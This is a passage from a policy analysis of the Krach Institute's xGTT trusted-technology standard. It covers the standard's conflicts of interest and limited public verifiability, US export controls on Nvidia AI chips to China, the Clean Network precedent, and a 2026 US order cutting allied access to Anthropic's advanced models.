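The more serious objection is a conflict of interest. Several of the corporate partners the Krach Institute named in 2025, including Anthropic and Google, work in sectors the standard covers. The institute could therefore end up scoring both its supporters and their competitors.

Several governors also have ties to companies that the institute might rate. Besides the head of Google's Jigsaw, they include Takashi Oda of the Japanese telecoms company NTT and Tom Sonderman, who was on the board in mid-2026 and heads the chipmaker SkyWater. Two others used to be executives at Intel and Zscaler, both partners of the institute. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because people who know an industry well usually come from it. The usual remedy is for members to withdraw from decisions that affect their employers, but no such rule appears on the institute's site.

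The commission report includes an earlier example of this approach, which the commissioners count as a success. While Krach ran DocuSign, its head of trust strategy, Heather Petersen, helped set up an association that wrote xDTM, a standard for digital transactions. DocuSign announced in 2016 that it complied with the standard. More than 300 companies endorsed xDTM, but a company that helps write a standard has an advantage in meeting it. Petersen is now on the xGTT board.

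None of this shows that the institute has favoured anyone. It could deal with most of the problem by having an outside body rate its partners, or at least by disclosing the partnership on the score card. The certification centre it planned in 2024 might have provided some independence, depending on who ran it.

### What outsiders can check

The institute also defends the assessment by saying that 90% of it is "verifiable from public sources alone". If the figure refers to the 25 criteria, counting both the red lines and the scored items, all but two or three can be checked without private information. This is a strength because the institute can rate a company that refuses to cooperate, and a competitor or journalist could repeat the work and challenge the result.

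Public sources are weaker evidence about AI, though. They show a developer's published policies and the court cases it has lost, but seldom what went wrong in its internal tests unless the developer discloses it. A developer that reports its failures might gain points for transparency but lose them for security, while a secretive competitor avoids the security penalty.

In September 2026 the institute's site gave the number of criteria and the weights of the pillars, but it did not list the seventeen criteria, the eight red lines or any company's score. An outsider therefore could not have repeated any of the ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the doctrine's demand that meaningful information be "publicly available and easily accessible".

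There is equally little evidence that governments use the standard. In mid-2026, months before the formal launch, the website said that "governments use xGTT to align policy, procurement, and cooperation", but it did not name any that did. In September the site had nine endorsements, four from the standard's own governors and two from members of the institute's parliamentary caucuses. The other three came from Gila Gamliel, Israel's technology minister; the head of an American think tank; and an executive of SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Gamliel's endorsement is the closest to official backing, but she called the standard "an important tool" without committing Israel to following it in procurement.

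## Export controls and cooperation among allies

The Krach Institute describes technology as a contest, but it has written little about export controls, the strongest measure Washington has taken against Chinese AI. These controls limit what companies may sell, while a rating like the xGTT Standard can only influence what people buy.

### Export controls in the commission report

The commission divided its proposals into offensive, defensive and force-multiplier strategies. Offensive strategies make free societies stronger, for example by speeding up innovation. Defensive strategies keep technology, research and money away from rivals. Force multipliers bring in other countries and companies, for example through partnerships with developing nations. Export controls are clearly defensive, but they do not appear in the commission's chart of strategies, where the closest entry is "Protect Critical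 Technology".

Export controls are not among the Krach Institute report's five imperatives, the areas where the commissioners wanted action within five years: education and research, international standards, supply chains, capital markets, and company boards. The section on education mentions export controls only as one of the subjects that diplomats and executives struggle to follow. In the section on supply chains, the commissioners treated export restrictions as a weapon used by China, citing the rare earths that Beijing withheld from Japan in 2010 and its curbs on gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023.

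The proposals on boards and capital markets come closer to restricting China. The commissioners wanted directors to ask whether their Chinese business endangers their company or their country, and investors to stop funding technology that rivals could use against them. Krach had already pursued the second idea in office. In January 2021 he listed 44 parent companies and more than 1,100 subsidiaries as Chinese military companies, and American investors then had to sell their shares in them.

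The institute supports export controls in general terms. Its commissioners counted the power to block technology transfers among the free world's opportunities, and one of them, Nazak Nikakhtar, was assigned to the subject. But on its *Export Controls* page, the institute asks only for "a nuanced approach" that protects national interests without holding back innovation. Such an approach could justify either selling an advanced AI chip to China or refusing to.

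### What Giuda, Krach and Nikakhtar have said

The dispute over selling AI chips to China has centred on two Nvidia products, the H20 and the H200. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier US limits. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its China sales in exchange for export licences, Fortune (2025) reported. That December he allowed sales of the much stronger H200, for a fee of 25%. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, although it was a generation behind Nvidia's newest.

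Giuda, Krach, Nikakhtar and the institute do not appear to have taken a public position on either decision, but their more general remarks hint at where they might stand.

Nikakhtar takes the strictest position. In an interview with GZERO Media (2024), she argued that Chinese law forbids Chinese companies from complying with US national security rules, so anything America exports to them will end up with the Chinese military. She said the US government should ask, before granting a licence, whether it can tolerate the Chinese government having the technology. She also wanted looser rules for allies, so that companies could replace the sales they lost in China. The H200 would presumably fail her test, but she gave the interview more than a year before Trump's decision, and she spoke as a partner at a law firm, not for the institute.

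Giuda has tried to account for both national security and sales. In 2024 Bloomberg asked her about a chip that Nvidia was preparing to fit within US limits. She said American companies must not add to China's ability to "beat us in technologies like artificial intelligence", but also that "there's a way to make money" (Krach Institute, *Michelle Giuda on Bloomberg TV*, 2024). She did not say whether selling that chip would be acceptable.

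Giuda returned to the subject on 16 November 2026, during a scandal at Nvidia. The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts the company's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. EconoTimes' *Giuda calls for stronger chip controls and support for Nvidia* (2026) lists her five priorities: establishing what had happened at Nvidia, supporting its long-term success, putting national security expertise on every American board, keeping export controls strong, and making American technology leadership unquestioned.

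Strong export controls were a priority for Giuda in 2026, although they had not been an imperative for the commission in 2024. Such controls are in tension with her support for Nvidia, which would like to sell more to China. She did not explain which should take precedence.

Krach has been the least specific. At SEMICON West in 2025, he celebrated the revival of American chipmaking and called trust "the ultimate competitive advantage", according to *Keith Krach Delivers Keynote at SEMICON West* (2025) in the institute's newsletter, Tech Diplomacy Now. That is advice on how to win customers, and it doesn't cover which ones a chipmaker should turn away.

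### Control, promotion and leverage

Washington has used AI exports for control, promotion and leverage. Control means keeping advanced technology from rivals, and promotion means getting as many friendly countries as possible to adopt it. Leverage means selling technology to keep the buyer dependent, or trading export licences for something else the government wants.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025, extending export controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely. Most other countries faced caps, and China and Russia remained shut out. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Fortune (2025) suggested at the time that Trump might want to use extra licences to bargain with the "second-tier" countries. His administration instead dropped the rule in May, days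 before companies had to comply.

The rule would have been awkward for the institute because it capped three of the countries with their own commissioners, India, Israel and Romania. It also capped Estonia, the home of the commission's co-chair, Kersti Kaljulaid. A government that treats countries as possible sources of leaks will find it hard to recruit them as partners.

The Trump administration then turned to promoting exports, with a programme to export America's "full AI technology stack". Kerry (2026) describes the programme in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* as a way to carry out the government's AI Action Plan.

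The chip sales to China were closer to leverage. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued for selling China enough to keep its developers on American technology. The Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* pointed out that this conflicts with Beijing's plan to free itself from American suppliers. China has since acted on that plan by limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which makes it hard to keep its developers dependent on them. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August Beijing let some through to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US licence, but most had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026)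 reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

China also has leverage through its controls on rare earths. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues that these controls frightened Washington into a détente over technology, and that the United States may lose its long-term advantage as a result. US officials' handling of export licences also hardly suggests a careful bargain. Kessler, a top US official, pushed staff to approve exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to a report in The Information that Stanciuc (2026) summarised in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

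The institute's position is closest to promoting American technology abroad. In November 2026 Giuda wanted the world to adopt American chips and models, including open-weight ones, faster than China could spread its own. She and Nikakhtar would combine this with controls on sales to China. Nobody at the institute seems to have defended selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. Giuda expects an "incremental grinding struggle" until the two economies separate, and that separation would leave little dependence to exploit.

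### Would strict chip controls work?

The strongest argument for strict export controls rests on the United States' large lead in computing power. AI developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Rhodium Group writes that Anthropic and many China hawks believe the United States has limited time to turn its lead in computing power into a lead in recursive self-improvement.

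They also argue that export controls make it possible for American developers to slow down if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to warrant it, since American developers can realistically do so only if Chinese developers slow down too.

On the other side, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others in the industry expect self-improvement to be a normal step in AI's development. They say tighter controls would push China to build its own chips sooner and lose the chance to keep it dependent. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths, as it has before.

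Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite export controls. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be roughly a million chips, far more than the few H200s that China had officially received by the summer.

Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under different scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the government stops H200 sales, smuggling and unregulated rental.

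| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

These estimates weaken Huang's objection. Even if strict controls caused Chinese production to take off, the United States would still have five times as much computing power as China, the same advantage it would have if controls were lenient and Chinese production fell short of expectations. However, this ratio does not account for Nvidia's lost revenue or any Chinese retaliation, and the strict scenario depends on enforcement that Washington has not yet achieved. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between strict and lenient controls is most likely.

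On computing power alone, then, strict controls look better, provided someone enforces them. The Commerce Department moved in that direction in November 2026 with a rule that stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres, requires licences for five countries where diversion is likely, and limits Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Nikakhtar had asked for something similar in 2024, when she called the existing rules "very porous" and said broader rules would leave fewer ways around them.

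But much of the enforcement has to happen abroad. The data centres are largely in Southeast Asia, and allied companies make many of the machines and chips involved. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls on the Soviet bloc and their lessons for controls on China, notes that the Biden administration had to negotiate its chip restrictions with close allies. The institute has more experience of that kind of diplomacy than of writing export rules.

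### The Clean Network as a model

That experience comes from the Clean Network, Krach's campaign to keep Huawei out of 5G. According to the commission, 60 countries with about two-thirds of world GDP and more than 200 telecom companies joined and committed to excluding untrusted suppliers.

The commission bases its account on a news article from December 2020, when Krach was still running the campaign. Even if the count is right, it counts only promises and does not show how much Huawei equipment the operators removed, or how many governments would have excluded the company without the campaign.

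American sanctions were also hurting Huawei at the time. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, and its government gave new US export controls on the company's chip supply as the main reason. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes commentators who thought the sanctions had left Huawei "crippled" or "decimated", but by August 2026 Krach was warning about the company's growth abroad. The campaign probably helped keep Huawei out of many rich countries' networks, but it is much less clear how much it achieved beyond the effect of the sanctions.

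AI models are harder to restrict than 5G equipment. Only a handful of companies make 5G networks, and a government can tell its few mobile operators which of them to avoid, then check the masts. But anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and customers may never learn which model a product uses. Two hundred software developers would also be a tiny share of their industry, unlike the two hundred telecom companies, which were a large share of theirs.

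The model fits chips and cloud computing better, because they have few suppliers and the equipment is physical. But in 5G the United States had no national champion, so it asked allies to buy from European and Korean companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Allies could take its warnings about Huawei as advice from a government with little to sell. They cannot see its advice on AI that way, because it is asking them to depend on American companies.

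Banning Chinese models would achieve less than offering something better. The commission seems to have understood this, since one of its principles was to show partners the benefits of trusted technology "rather than merely opposing untrusted alternatives". Giuda's call for American open-weight models follows the same logic, because a developer who can download Kimi K3 for free will want an alternative that is also free and about as good.

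### Trusted interdependence

*The New AI Doctrine*, a July 2026 *Newsweek* essay by Baldoni and Khodorkovsky, is the fullest recent statement of how allies should cooperate on AI. It warns democracies against two outcomes, one in which a few platforms capture most of the value of AI and another in which each country builds its own isolated and inferior AI stack.

Roberto Baldoni is a former head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, and Len Khodorkovsky is senior adviser to Krach, the institute's chairman. The essay carries a note that the views are the writer's own, so it is not an official position. But it uses the institute's definition of trusted technology almost word for word, and the institute republished it.

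Their alternative is "trusted interdependence", meaning that a country can rely on its partners without becoming vulnerable to them. They propose to achieve this through "democratic coupling", in which allies deliberately join their markets and institutions. Partners could then pool computing power, minerals, capital, research and talent without establishing trust again for each deal. They would use a standard such as xGTT to decide whom to trust.

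One example is a project in Panama to check the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment passing through the country. The project is part of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition for secure AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, who designed the coalition, now holds Krach's old post at the State Department.

Baldoni and Khodorkovsky write that 35 nations signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at the Pax Silica summit in Washington, while Kerry writes that 24 governments came together in the Pax Silica declaration. These are different documents, so both numbers can be right, but the 35 signatories are not necessarily all members of the coalition.

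The essay's strongest argument is that full self-sufficiency is a mistake. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary now at Brookings, agrees that no country, including the United States and China, can build the whole AI stack alone. The essay is less convincing about who would hold the partners to their promises. Baldoni and Khodorkovsky worry that technology giants could replace "public sovereignty" with "private sovereignty", and they insist that any standard must be open and independently assessable. The xGTT Standard does not yet meet that condition, because the institute's own staff do the ratings. Baldoni and Khodorkovsky also attribute the danger of political coercion to authoritarian governments, although a friendly government had just cut off its allies.

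### When Washington cut off its allies

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

Helberg defended the restrictions as a brief measure to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (2026). The safety concern is serious because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could help attackers exploit them before defenders fix them. A government with no way to intervene would be negligent.

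The order nevertheless treated Japan and Estonia like China. Nikakhtar had asked for flexible rules for allies and tight ones for adversaries. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. According to Kerry, 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. He compared the damage with the aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, when President Obama alarmed people in other countries by reassuring Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them.

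A model that foreigners can lose in this way is hard to call trusted by the institute's own definition, because allied customers had no say in the order. An American could argue that Washington restored access within three weeks and was not trying to punish anyone, unlike Beijing when it withheld rare earths from Japan. That difference matters a good deal, but a hospital or ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement whatever the motive. A rating of Anthropic would also miss much of this risk, because the government made the decision.

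Allies can trust American suppliers for many purposes, but they would be unwise to run anything essential on a model that the US government can withdraw overnight. The government could reduce the risk by exempting close allies from withdrawal orders or by promising them notice and time to switch. A cautious government would need such guarantees before it could accept Baldoni and Khodorkovsky's "democratic coupling".

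American open-weight models would protect allies better, since nobody can recall a copy that allies already have on their own machines. But Chinese developers could download the same models, and export controls could no longer prevent it. For the most capable models, Washington will have to choose between giving allies a copy they can keep and retaining the power to deny China access. Giuda has called for both open-weight models and strong export controls, but has not said which models she would release and which she would restrict.
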